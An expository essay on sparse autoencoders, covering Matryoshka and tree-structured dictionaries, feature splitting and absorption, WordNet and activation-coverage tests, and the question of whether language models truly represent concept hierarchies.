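# Whether language models organize concepts in the hierarchy that nested dictionaries assume

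## Sparse autoencoders, nested dictionaries and concept hierarchies

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last list to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out which concepts those numbers represent. Some concepts form a hierarchy, as an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. When a model processes the word "owl", it may represent "animal", "bird" and "owl" as separate levels of meaning, with the specific concept built on the general ones. It may also represent "owl" as a single undivided concept, which people then place under "bird" and "animal" because they classify owls that way.

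In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) described a tool that splits a model's internal numbers into thousands of ordered units. They expected general concepts to come early in the order and specific ones late. The tool may uncover this hierarchy if the model has one, but otherwise the order comes from the tool itself.

### Vectors and directions

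An activation vector is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer while it processes one token. The list has 768 numbers in a small model trained on children's stories that Bussmann and colleagues examined, and several thousand in large models. Researchers speak of directions and angles because a list of 768 numbers also describes an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. The vector for "owl" changes from layer to layer and from sentence to sentence, since it also carries information from the preceding words.

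Every token in the vocabulary has, in addition, an unembedding vector, which stays the same in all contexts. The model uses it at the very end, to score that token as the possible next one. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final activation vector after a text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The probability that y comes next is then

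P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

where the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up", and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The better the unembedding vector of "owl" lines up with the final activation vector, the likelier "owl" becomes.

Researchers can look for a hierarchy in the activation vectors that arise while the model processes text about owls, or in the fixed vector it uses to predict the word "owl". Findings about one may not apply to the other. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' approach handles only concepts that a single token can name, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among baseball players.

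Concepts in a language model are usually thought to correspond to directions in the space of its activation vectors, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall the best-known example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. They call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. The vector for "owl" might then be the sum of an animal direction, a bird direction and an owl direction, plus whatever the context contributes.

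Park and colleagues give a stricter test for a direction. Adding a concept's direction to the final activation vector should make the concept more probable in the output without changing the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of it. An animal direction should also leave the relative probabilities of mammals and birds unchanged, because otherwise it would be a mixture of "animal" and something more specific.

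*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak claim, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all are. Breaking whole activation vectors into concept directions relies on something close to the strong claim.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Most concepts do not have their own entry in the list of activations, which makes interpretation harder. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation, which Elhage and colleagues developed, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions almost at right angles to one another. The features interfere with one another, but only a little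 as long as few are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. Researchers run the language model over a large amount of text, collect its activation vectors (eight billion of them, in the work of Bricken and colleagues) and train the SAE to rebuild each one as a sum:

activation vector ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset. Each d is a vector the SAE has learned, and each f is a nonnegative number that gives the strength of that vector on the current token. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its vector d and its strength f. The dictionary is the whole set of vectors, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) called a "feature dictionary". For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents.

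Because the dictionary has far more vectors than dimensions, many different sums can rebuild the same activation vector, and accuracy alone cannot determine which to use. Training therefore favors sums with few active latents, either by penalizing the sum of their strengths or by capping how many can be active. This sparsity also fits the fact that most text has nothing to do with any given concept, such as owls, so a latent for owls should be off most of the time. It also makes the active latents easier to inspect, since a person can look through forty of them but hardly forty thousand.

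A person or another model labels a latent by looking at the text on which it is active. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and even on pictures of it. They note that this evidence alone would also fit a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. The narrower label needs a check that the strongest activations occur only for this bridge. Labeling a latent therefore requires establishing how general its concept is.

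Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they took no firm position. This doubt about the decomposition itself also applies, and matters more, when the features are arranged in a hierarchy.

### How sparsity breaks up general concepts

"Animal" is a parent concept, and "owl" is a child concept that falls under it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines this relation between features by when they are active, so that a child is never active without its parent. This condition creates a conflict with sparsity.

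Suppose the activation vector for "owl" is the sum of three directions, one each for "animal", "bird" and "owl", all of length one and at right angles to each other. A dictionary with a latent for each direction rebuilds the vector perfectly, with three active latents and a total strength of 3. A dictionary with one latent that points along the sum also rebuilds it perfectly, with one active latent and a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The second dictionary is sparser whether training counts active latents or adds up their strengths, although the first matches how the vector was formed.

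One of two possible results is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace the general one. The dictionary has separate latents for owls, trout and horses, each with a vector that includes the animal direction, but no latent for animals in general. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a single punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Splitting does not always do much harm. Chanin and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with L that splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase L, both of which are still easy to recognize.

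Feature absorption is harder to spot. The general latent remains, but it is inactive on some cases that a more specific latent covers. An "animal" latent is active on trout, horses and beetles but not on owls, because the owl latent supplies the animal direction there. Chanin and colleagues took the idea from a latent for words that start with S, which was inactive on "short" because a latent for that word included the S direction. Someone who looks at the text on which such a latent is most active will find only good examples, give it the obvious label and miss the gap. Chanin and colleagues worry most about absorption in latents that people might use to monitor for bias or deception.

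Both descriptions assume that the model represents "animal" when it processes "owl". If the model has only an undivided owl representation at that layer, the "animal" latent's inactivity on "owl" is not a gap. Bussmann and colleagues hedge this assumption when they introduce splitting, writing that the model *might* use the general concept that has disappeared from the dictionary.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

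The order of the latents is arbitrary in an ordinary SAE, but it matters in a Matryoshka SAE, which is named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE uses a series of dictionary sizes, for instance 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. The first 128 latents reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, then the first 512, which include those 128, reconstruct it again, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the four reconstruction errors. Latent 50 therefore contributes to all four reconstructions, while latent 5,000 contributes only to the last.

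One reason to expect general concepts to come first is that the smallest dictionary has few latents. With only 128 to cover all text, a latent for animals would be more useful than one for owls because it would help on many more tokens. The larger dictionaries have room for specific concepts like owls.

The other part of the argument is about absorption. If the "animal" latent is among the first 128 and the "owl" latent comes after the first 2,048, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the vector for "owl" without an owl latent. If the "animal" latent were inactive there, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct every owl poorly, and so would the next two. Training therefore favors keeping "animal" active on owls and using the owl latent only for what the general latents have not already supplied.

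The argument is sound, but its premises concern only how useful a latent is for reconstructing vectors. A latent that helps on many tokens is broad in that sense. Whether it is also general in meaning, as "animal" is more general than "owl", depends on what the training objective favours in practice.

### WordNet

To judge whether an order runs from general to specific, researchers need a list, made without using any SAE, of which concepts are more general than others. The usual choice is WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) explain its design in *Introduction to WordNet*. Words with the same meaning form a set, and labelled links connect the sets. The relevant link is "is a kind of", which applies when native speakers accept "An x is a (kind of) y". These links lead from "canary" up through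 finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate to animal. Each concept inherits everything true of the concept above it and adds at least one distinguishing feature.

Inheritance saves space because the database records that animals have skin once, at "animal", instead of repeating it for each species. When an SAE trained to be sparse absorbs a feature, it repeats the shared information. It adds the animal direction to the vector for owls, and may do the same for trout and horses.

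Miller and colleagues designed WordNet to reflect how people store words, and they reported a dispute about that storage much like the one about language models. In experiments by Collins and Quillian in 1969, people confirmed "A canary can sing" faster than "A canary can fly", and took longer still to confirm "A canary has skin". This suggested that they looked up flying under "bird" and skin under "animal". But people also confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", though both birds are one step below "bird" in the hierarchy. Many psychologists concluded that memory does not work by inheritance. Miller and colleagues continued to assume that it does, and proposed that reaction times measure how people use words, not how their meanings are organized. They conceded that it was still unsettled whether people inherit general facts or store them again with each specific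 word.

WordNet records how lexicographers arranged English, based on a contested theory of human memory. For many purposes, that is enough to make it a useful standard for assessing models. Park and colleagues, for example, take a WordNet entry such as "mammal", gather all the vocabulary words that fall under it and estimate a vector for the concept from those words' unembedding vectors. They can then compare the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "dog". A match with WordNet's hierarchy would show that the model's geometry agrees with the database on those words, but further evidence would be needed to show that the model builds "dog" out of "animal".

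### What people read into the order

Many users of Matryoshka SAEs treat a latent's position as a sign of its generality. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes early latents as encouraged to capture "broad, high-frequency features" and later ones as free to specialize, which conflates a concept's generality with its frequency. *Glyph* (2026), which applies the method to medical images, reports and laboratory results, states that the smaller dictionaries must encode coarser concepts, "producing a hierarchical concept space". *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives much the same account of vectors that represent items in a recommendation system. Language models, medical data and recommended items have little in common, so the similarity of the descriptions suggests that they come from the training method, and they would be the same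 whether or not the underlying vectors had any hierarchy.

A real hierarchy would be useful. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that large dictionaries are hard to navigate and that changing a model's behaviour through them can mean adjusting many latents at once. With a hierarchy, a person could start from "animal" and follow the links to everything beneath it. But the paper also observes that researchers have not agreed on what such a hierarchy must satisfy and have relied heavily on illustrative examples. An example that places "punctuation" above "comma" is persuasive partly because readers already know that commas are punctuation.

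The taxonomy an SAE learns may not be the one the model uses. Someone who wants a model to stop writing about animals might suppress the "animal" latent and expect the model to stop writing about owls too. If the link between "animal" and "owl" exists only in the dictionary, suppressing the latent may have little effect on what the model writes about owls.

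## What a nested dictionary assumes about concepts

A Matryoshka dictionary can have an "animal" latent near the start and an "owl" latent near the end even if the model never connects owls with animals. To test whether it does, researchers need to decide where to look for a hierarchy and what would count as one.

### The world, the model and the dictionary

A hierarchy of concepts can exist in the world, in the model or in the dictionary. In the world, it consists of facts about kinds of things, such as that every owl is a bird, and of the classifications that biologists and lexicographers build on those facts. In the model, it consists of relations among the concepts that the activation vectors represent. For example, the vectors for owls and trout might share a part that the vectors for hammers lack. In the dictionary, it consists of how the latents are ordered, which are active on the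 same tokens and which have similar vectors.

Researchers often assume, without testing it, that a hierarchy in the world also exists in the model. Bussmann and colleagues start from "the inherent hierarchical structure of real-world features", a phrase that could describe either the world or the model. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write that an activation vector that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". The essay *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* sets the probability of "elephant" without "animal" to zero, "because of hierarchy". Zero is correct for actual elephants, but it is a hypothesis about a model, because a network trained to predict text may represent "elephant" at some layer without representing "animal" there.

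Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat feature splitting in a dictionary as direct evidence that the model has a hierarchy. This inference is weak because any method that covers a cloud of points with more and more vectors will divide the cloud more finely. A reader can then group the fine divisions under the coarse ones, even if the cloud has no levels of its own.

Other work compares the dictionary's hierarchy with an external taxonomy, not with the model's own organization of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a Matryoshka SAE on an image model's vectors for photographs of living things, with groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the species labels. For each latent, the researchers took the 16 images that activated it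 most and measured how far down the tree of species the images' closest common ancestors lay. This depth correlated with the latent's group, so the dictionary's order broadly agreed with the biologists'. But larger groups can divide the images more finely than smaller ones, so if closely related species simply look more alike, the result would be much the same without any hierarchy in the model.

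Artificial data avoid some of this uncertainty because their designers know the hierarchy. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates vectors from a set of trees and sets a child's strength to zero whenever its parent is inactive. Bussmann and colleagues' artificial data also form a tree in which a feature can appear only with its parent. Success on such data shows that an SAE can recover this kind of hierarchy when it exists, but doesn't show that language models have such a hierarchy.

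### Five claims about the model

Applied to a model, "concepts are hierarchical" can mean any of five things.

| Claim | What it means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | The model represents general concepts, such as "animal", separately from specific ones, such as "owl". | Every direction that makes animal words more probable also favours particular animals, such as mammals over birds. |
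| Implication | On every token where the model represents the child, it also represents the parent. | "Owl" is present and "animal" absent on more tokens than measurement error can explain. |
| Shared part | The child's concept vector is the parent's plus a refinement, and the parent's vector is the same for all its children. | The part that marks an owl as an animal points in a different direction from the part that marks a trout as one. |
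| Order | One ranking from general to specific fits all the concepts the model represents. | Reasonable measures of generality rank the same concepts differently. |
| Single parent | Every concept except the top one has exactly one immediate parent. | Accounting for a concept takes two parents, neither of which falls under the other. |

Two of these claims, including the one about a shared part, are easy to state so loosely that they cannot fail. Any vector equals any other vector plus a remainder, so "owl" is also "hammer" plus the difference between them. The claim about a shared part has content only because a single "animal" vector must work for owls, trout and horses, and must represent what they have in common as animals. Hierarchical orthogonality is a stronger claim because it also requires the refinement to be at right angles to the parent's vector.

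The other is order. The concepts in any hierarchy without loops can be listed so that every parent comes before its children, as in "punctuation, comma, animal, bird, owl" or "animal, bird, owl, punctuation, comma". Ranking all concepts by generality also requires deciding whether "comma" is more general than "bird". "Comma" is more general if the measure is frequency, since most text contains commas and little of it mentions birds, but "bird" is far more general if the measure is the number of kinds that fall under each concept.

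Grandien and colleagues also propose a graded version of implication, in which a parent should be at least as strongly active as its child when both are active. They require this only on average. In their example, "tennis racket" is a child of "tennis", but an image can clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash. The hierarchy also depends on the relation that defines it. They place "tennis racket" under "tennis" because it is a specific aspect of the sport, while WordNet's "is a kind of" relation would place it under "racket". If both relations count, "tennis racket" has two parents.

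### How the claims come apart

A model's concepts can have different levels of generality without forming a tree. "Red" falls under "colour" and "square" under "shape", but they share no parent. A red square falls under both "red" and "square", so it has two parents, neither obviously more general than the other. Sparsity can hide this structure. Bussmann and colleagues describe SAEs that merge "red" and "triangle" into one "red triangle" latent, even where the model treats colour and shape independently, because one active latent is sparser than two.

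A model can also have a general concept but not represent it when processing text about a more specific one. Suppose a model has an "animal" direction, which is present in text about animals in general, and an undivided "owl" representation at right angles to it. Although every owl is an animal, the model represents only "owl" while it processes a story about one. It may still answer correctly when someone asks whether owls are animals, by making the connection at that point. Such a model has levels, but the claims about implication and the shared part don't hold for it.

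One of those two claims can fail while the other holds or nearly holds, because implication concerns individual tokens while a concept vector often averages over many. If the "animal" direction is present at full strength on 90% of owl tokens and missing from the rest, the average owl vector contains 0.9 times the "animal" vector. The shared part looks almost intact in that average, even though implication fails on one owl token in ten. A model could also mark every owl and every trout as an animal but use one direction for owls and another for trout. A sufficiently flexible detector would find "animal" on all of those tokens, but the owl and trout vectors would have no "animal" part in common.

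### Which claims each kind of dictionary relies on

In a Matryoshka SAE, each larger reconstruction keeps the vectors of the smaller ones and adds more, which suits a model whose specific concepts consist of general ones plus refinements. The method therefore assumes that specific concepts share a part with general ones, that concepts come in levels, with general ones for the early latents to represent, and that those general concepts belong in the early groups. Training produces an ordered dictionary even if all three assumptions are false of the model, but they matter when someone interprets the dictionary's order as the model's own.

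That order is coarse because the training objective ranks only the groups of latents that each dictionary size adds, and does not rank latents within a group. For Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Bussmann and colleagues used five nested dictionaries, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The largest adds a group of 34,816 latents, more than half the total. WordNet's chain from "canary" up to "animal" contains more than five concepts, so if each had a latent, at least two would share a group. A parent and child in the same group take part in the same reconstructions, so nesting does not protect the parent from absorption by the child. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new dictionary sizes at random for each training batch. This extends the ranking to individual latents, so it relies more heavily on the claim that a single order exists.

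The Matryoshka objective contains no links between individual latents. A late "red square" latent can be active together with an early "red" latent and an early "square" latent, so a latent can have more than one parent. The objective also does not require a parent to be active whenever its child is, so the "owl" latent can be active while the "animal" latent is not. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes nested dictionaries as modelling hierarchy mainly across dictionary sizes, not between individual features. Researchers have to look for parent–child pairs after training, often by measuring activation coverage, the share of a child latent's active tokens on which the proposed parent is also active.

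Tree-structured dictionaries enforce both implication and single parents. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), each latent below the top level has one assigned parent and is set to zero whenever that parent is inactive. Muchane and colleagues attach a small SAE to each general latent, run it only when the general latent is active, and keep only one of its latents at a time. "Corgi" can therefore be active only when "dog" is, and never at the same time as "greyhound" under the same parent. Activation coverage for a parent and its child is 100% by construction, whatever the model represents.

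In these trees, a child latent need not be related in meaning to its parent when the two are first linked. Cao and colleagues periodically assign new parents to latents that have stopped activating, and give more children to parents with a larger accumulated reconstruction error. This adds latents where the dictionary needs capacity, and later training has to bring their meanings in line with those of their parents.

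Luo and colleagues also arrange latents in a tree, but their child latents substitute for the parent, whereas those in a Matryoshka dictionary add to it. They train four complete SAEs, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and assign each latent to the most similar one in the next smaller SAE. A penalty then pulls each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's contributions. If "owl" is the only active child of "bird" on a token, the penalty is lowest when both latents contribute exactly the same vector, so it discourages any difference between them. Luo and colleagues leave the 20% of latents with the weakest matches unassigned because, they argue, not all features fit a taxonomy.

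### Where a dolphin belongs

Much of what people write about dolphins concerns fins, nets and the open sea, as it does for fish, but a dolphin is a mammal, so "fish" is not a parent of "dolphin". "Sea animal" is a parent, however, and it includes some mammals and some fish. Even a correct classification can therefore give "dolphin" two parents, "mammal" and "sea animal".

A model's representations may depend on both category membership and similarity. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) told four language models that one category had an invented property and asked whether another category had it too. For example, if birds are "daxable", are robins daxable? The models mostly extended the property to members of the category, but they were also more likely to say yes when the two categories were similar.

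The researchers then looked for the part of the activation vectors that determined the answer. They copied that part from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed as the classification predicted. In Gemma 2 9B, the answer changed as predicted in 85% of a balanced set of cases. The figure fell to 67% when they tested only members unlike their category and non-members that resembled it. A dolphin is an example of this kind of case, because it is an atypical mammal that resembles a fish. With a different measure of similarity, based on how people use words, the figure fell only from 90% to 85%. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models' representations entangle taxonomy with similarity.

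The categories a model represents may also depend on context. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that bears and whales probably share anatomical properties because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles might share a way of hunting because both are predators. A model might likewise represent a dolphin as a mammal in a sentence about milk and as a sea animal in a sentence about fishing nets. Implication would then fail for "mammal" in the second sentence, although the dolphin is still a mammal.

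A Matryoshka dictionary could accommodate this, with the "dolphin" latent active alongside "mammal" in the sentence about milk and alongside "sea animal" in the sentence about nets. In Cao and colleagues' tree, "dolphin" can have only one of them as its parent. If the parent is "sea animal", the "dolphin" latent cannot be active in the sentence about milk unless the "sea animal" latent is active there too. If the parent is "mammal", the same problem can occur in the sentence about nets.

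Suppose a dictionary places "dolphin" under "fish". This counts as an error when the dictionary is scored against WordNet. The dictionary may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model groups dolphins with fish. Telling which is true requires measuring the model's activation vectors.

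## When a specific feature is active, is the general one active too?

Of the five claims, implication is the simplest to check in a dictionary, because it only requires counting tokens. If the model treats owls as animals, the "animal" latent should be active wherever the "owl" latent is. Activation coverage measures how often this happens:

coverage = (tokens on which both parent and child are active) / (tokens on which the child is active).

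If "owl" is active on 200 tokens and "animal" is also active on 190 of them, the coverage is 0.95. If "animal" is active on 10,000 tokens altogether, the coverage in the other direction is only 0.019, so the counts support placing "owl" under "animal" but not the reverse. Researchers choose a threshold and treat any pair whose coverage exceeds it as parent and child.

### From similar strengths to shared tokens

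Coverage is closely related to masked cosine similarity, an older measure that Bricken and colleagues used to trace how features split. To compare two latents, they took the tokens on which one was active, listed both latents' strengths on those tokens, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when the strengths are proportional and 0 when the latents are never active together. They repeated this for the tokens on which the other latent was active and kept the larger value. The result is the same whichever latent comes first, so it cannot show which one is the parent.

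Bussmann and colleagues made the measure directional by computing it only on tokens where the proposed child is active. To try to discount latents that are barely active, they multiplied the result by the ratio of the child's maximum strength to the parent's. They accepted pairs that scored above 0.6, and used the measure to link latents across separately trained SAEs of increasing size. They cautioned that the resulting trees pick out groups of latents where absorption may occur and do not represent the model's full structure.

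If each latent is either on or off, the directed similarity before any scaling is the square root of the coverage. A coverage of 0.95 gives a similarity of 0.97, and a similarity of 0.6 requires the parent to be active on only 36% of the child's tokens. A threshold of 0.6 can therefore allow many exceptions to the rule that a child is never active without its parent.

### Perfect coverage without a shared meaning

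Even perfect coverage can link unrelated latents, as Cao and colleagues found in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. In one of their Tree SAEs, latent 3098 is active on 20% of tokens. They could find no meaning in those tokens, and the latent's vector lies close to the direction in which the activation vectors vary most. Yet most of the rarer, interpretable latents have perfect coverage with it, so by this measure it would be the parent of most of the dictionary.

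Cao and colleagues attribute this to how often the latent is active. But frequency alone does not explain it, because a latent active on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of an unrelated latent's tokens. Another possible cause is the Tree SAE's design, which guarantees perfect coverage for every assigned pair.

The other main example is latent 1343, which is active on time words such as "today", "morning" and weekdays, and is not unusually frequent. Three latents have perfect coverage with it. Two of them, 7487 (which represents "Monday") and 12625, are special cases of the same idea. The third, 15275, is active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent is only weakly active. Coverage includes any activity above zero, so weak activity on "Republican" counts as much as strong activity on "morning".

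The problem also occurs in dictionaries that do not enforce links between latents. In a Matryoshka SAE, Cao and colleagues examined two latents that both had coverage above 0.98 with the same proposed parent. One shared the parent's meaning, but the other represented a different concept. In a top-k SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents on each token, all five latents they examined with similarly high coverage were related to their parent. High coverage is therefore evidence of a relation, but some high-coverage pairs are accidental.

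### Adding a test of direction

To exclude the accidental pairs, Cao and colleagues added a "reconstruction condition", which requires both the parent's vector and the child's to help rebuild the child's concept.

They first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe learns to distinguish the tokens on which the child latent is active from all other tokens. Its weights form a vector of the same length as the activation vector, and Cao and colleagues take the direction of that vector as the true direction of the child's concept. They then compare it with the two dictionary vectors:

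score = the smaller of (t · c) and (t · p),

where t is the probe's direction, c the child's dictionary vector and p the parent's, all of length one. If the child's vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe and the parent's has 0.3, the score is 0.3. If the parent's vector is nearly at right angles to the probe, the score is close to zero however well the child's vector fits.

The condition gives the expected result in the cases above. The time latent aligns well with the probes for its two special cases and poorly with the probe for political words. Latent 3098, which is often active, aligns poorly with the probes for all ten children that Cao and colleagues checked.

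Choosing the general latent by direction alone would also lead to mistakes. For the "Monday" latent, the time latent's vector is only the third most aligned with the probe. Latent 4002 ranks second, but it is active on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent number prefixes. Its vector resembles that of "Monday", presumably because the words share letters. It fails the coverage test because a latent for number prefixes is not active wherever "Monday" is. Cao and colleagues therefore require both alignment and coverage.

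The probe's "true direction" depends on the child latent because the probe is trained to predict where that latent is active. If the latent misses some owls or includes some hawks, the probe learns the same mistakes. The probe may also give a genuine parent a low score. The animal direction doesn't help distinguish owls from other animals, so a probe trained to pick out owls can put most of its weight on features specific to owls, even if the model represents every owl as an animal.

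### Tree, Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and top-k SAEs

Cao and colleagues used the two conditions to compare Tree, Matryoshka, top-k and matching-pursuit SAEs, each with about 24,000 latents, on the activation vectors at layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones left unexplained. They trained each kind of SAE at several levels of sparsity. These ranged from about 32 to 80 active latents per token, except in the matching-pursuit SAEs, where the number varies more freely. At each level, the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had the same number of latents and nearly the same number active.

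For each SAE, they sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of the latents and looked for children by masked cosine similarity. In the Tree SAEs, they also used the links built into the tree. They trained a probe for each child and ranked all latents by how closely their vectors aligned with the probe. A pair passed if both the parent and the child were among the top five.

Substantially more pairs passed in the Tree SAEs than in any of the other three kinds, whichever method the researchers used to find children. Within the Tree SAEs, finding children through the built-in links worked slightly better than using masked cosine similarity. Tree SAEs also did better than Matryoshka SAEs with dictionaries of about 6,000 and 49,000 latents.

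The result also depends on how masked cosine similarity is computed. Cao and colleagues tried four versions and found that treating latents as on or off, without scaling, produced the most passing pairs. The version with graded strengths and scaling, which resembles the one Bussmann and colleagues used, produced the fewest. Cao and colleagues chose the version that produced the most passing pairs on Tree SAEs and then applied it to all four kinds of SAE, which may have put the other three at a disadvantage.

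The top-five rule may be another reason that pairs fail. If a dictionary has split "Monday" into several latents for different contexts, they may all align with the probe and push the general time latent out of the top five. The pair would then fail because of these near-duplicates, even if the time latent were a good parent.

### Whether the test favors Tree SAEs

A more basic objection is that a Tree SAE is trained to have the property that the test rewards. Cao and colleagues show this themselves, in a calculation with one parent, one child and a vector that points in the child's true direction. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct this vector from the parent and child together, while a Tree SAE must also reconstruct it from the parent alone. The table gives the errors in three cases, with the parent's and child's vectors at right angles and their strengths set to the best values.

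| How the vectors lie | Ordinary SAE's error | Tree SAE's error |
|---|---|---|
| The child's vector matches the concept, and the parent's is unrelated to it | 0 | 1 |
| Both vectors align with the concept equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| The parent's vector matches the concept, and the child's is unrelated to it | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary objective does not favor any of the three, whereas the tree objective penalizes an unrelated parent. A high score in a Tree SAE is therefore partly a sign that training worked, and would be unsurprising even if the language model did not build the child's concept out of the parent's.

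The tree objective does not inherently favor a hierarchy either, because its error is lowest when the parent takes over the child's concept completely. This calculation covers a parent with only one child. In a real dictionary, a parent with many children cannot match all of them at once, which may keep it general.

The objection has limits. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct activation vectors from its early latents alone, so training gives it some of the same advantage, and the Tree SAEs still did better. The objective also doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, since Cao and colleagues report that some of the tree's own links violate it. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that Tree SAEs produce more coherent pairs. But all four kinds of SAE were trained on the same model, so differences between their scores reflect the SAEs, not how hierarchical the model is.

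In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a test that is not tied to one architecture. They take families from WordNet, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, and estimate directions for them from the activations of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They then measure how much better an ordinary top-k dictionary matches the parent's direction than the children's. Their theory predicts that this advantage shrinks as the part specific to each child grows. After settling the method on one set of families, they tested it on new ones and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, in the predicted direction. When they replaced the true children with words from other families, none of 500 random groupings did as well.

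A dictionary trained without a tree or nesting reflects real families to some extent, although the random groupings did not match the real ones in both word frequency and similarity of wording at once. The test concerns the directions of vectors, so it does not establish that a parent latent is active whenever its child is. Zhang and colleagues had first planned a test on individual prompts, but its outcome depended largely on family size. They also use "absorption" for a dictionary that keeps the shared direction and drops the separate children, which is almost the opposite of its usual meaning.

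### Why a parent latent may be inactive

Coverage can be misleadingly high or low. If the "owl" latent is active on a token and the "animal" latent is not, the model may not be representing "animal" there, or it may be representing it but the dictionary has absorbed "animal" into the "owl" latent.

Bussmann and colleagues give an example from their model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent is active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. An SAE with 1,000 latents has a similar latent, but it is inactive on "Lily", which has its own latent. The "Lily" latent therefore has high coverage with the female-words latent in the smaller dictionary and almost none with the one in the larger dictionary. Both dictionaries describe the same activation vectors, so the difference cannot come from the model.

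Researchers have to examine the activation vectors to find out what the model represents on such a token. Chanin and colleagues did this for the word "short", which did not activate their latent for words starting with S. A probe trained on the activation vectors still detected the S. The latent for "short" had only about a fifth of the main S latent's alignment with the probe, but it was about five times as strong on that token, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S when naming the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from that latent's vector, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represented and used the parent concept even though the parent latent was inactive.

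The general feature is inactive in such cases, a failure called absorption, often enough to make coverage an unreliable guide to the model. On Gemma 2 2B activations, with about 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for first-letter features in a standard SAE and 0.05 in a Matryoshka SAE. The rate also depends on sparsity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that top-k SAEs with about 65,000 latents absorbed 22–32% of the tokens when 20 to 40 latents were active, while every top-k SAE with at least 160 active latents absorbed 2.4% or less.

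The same study found another reason for a missing parent. In some very sparse SAEs of an older design, the latents for a letter were active on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other latent supplied the letter's direction on the rest. The probe could detect the letter on those remaining tokens, but the dictionary did not represent it.

Sometimes the parent latent stays weakly active while another latent makes up the difference. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, calls this partial absorption. Coverage counts the parent as present on these tokens, just as it counted the time latent as present on "Republican". Raising the minimum strength would remove some accidental pairs, but also some genuine parents.

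### What probes find without a dictionary

Probes on the activation vectors avoid these problems and could in principle test implication in the model itself. A researcher could train an "animal" probe on text about many animals but not owls, then apply it to owls in ordinary sentences. The training text excludes owls because a probe trained on them could learn to recognize them separately, without relying on anything they share with other animals. If the probe missed owls much more often than other animals excluded from its training, that would cast doubt on implication.

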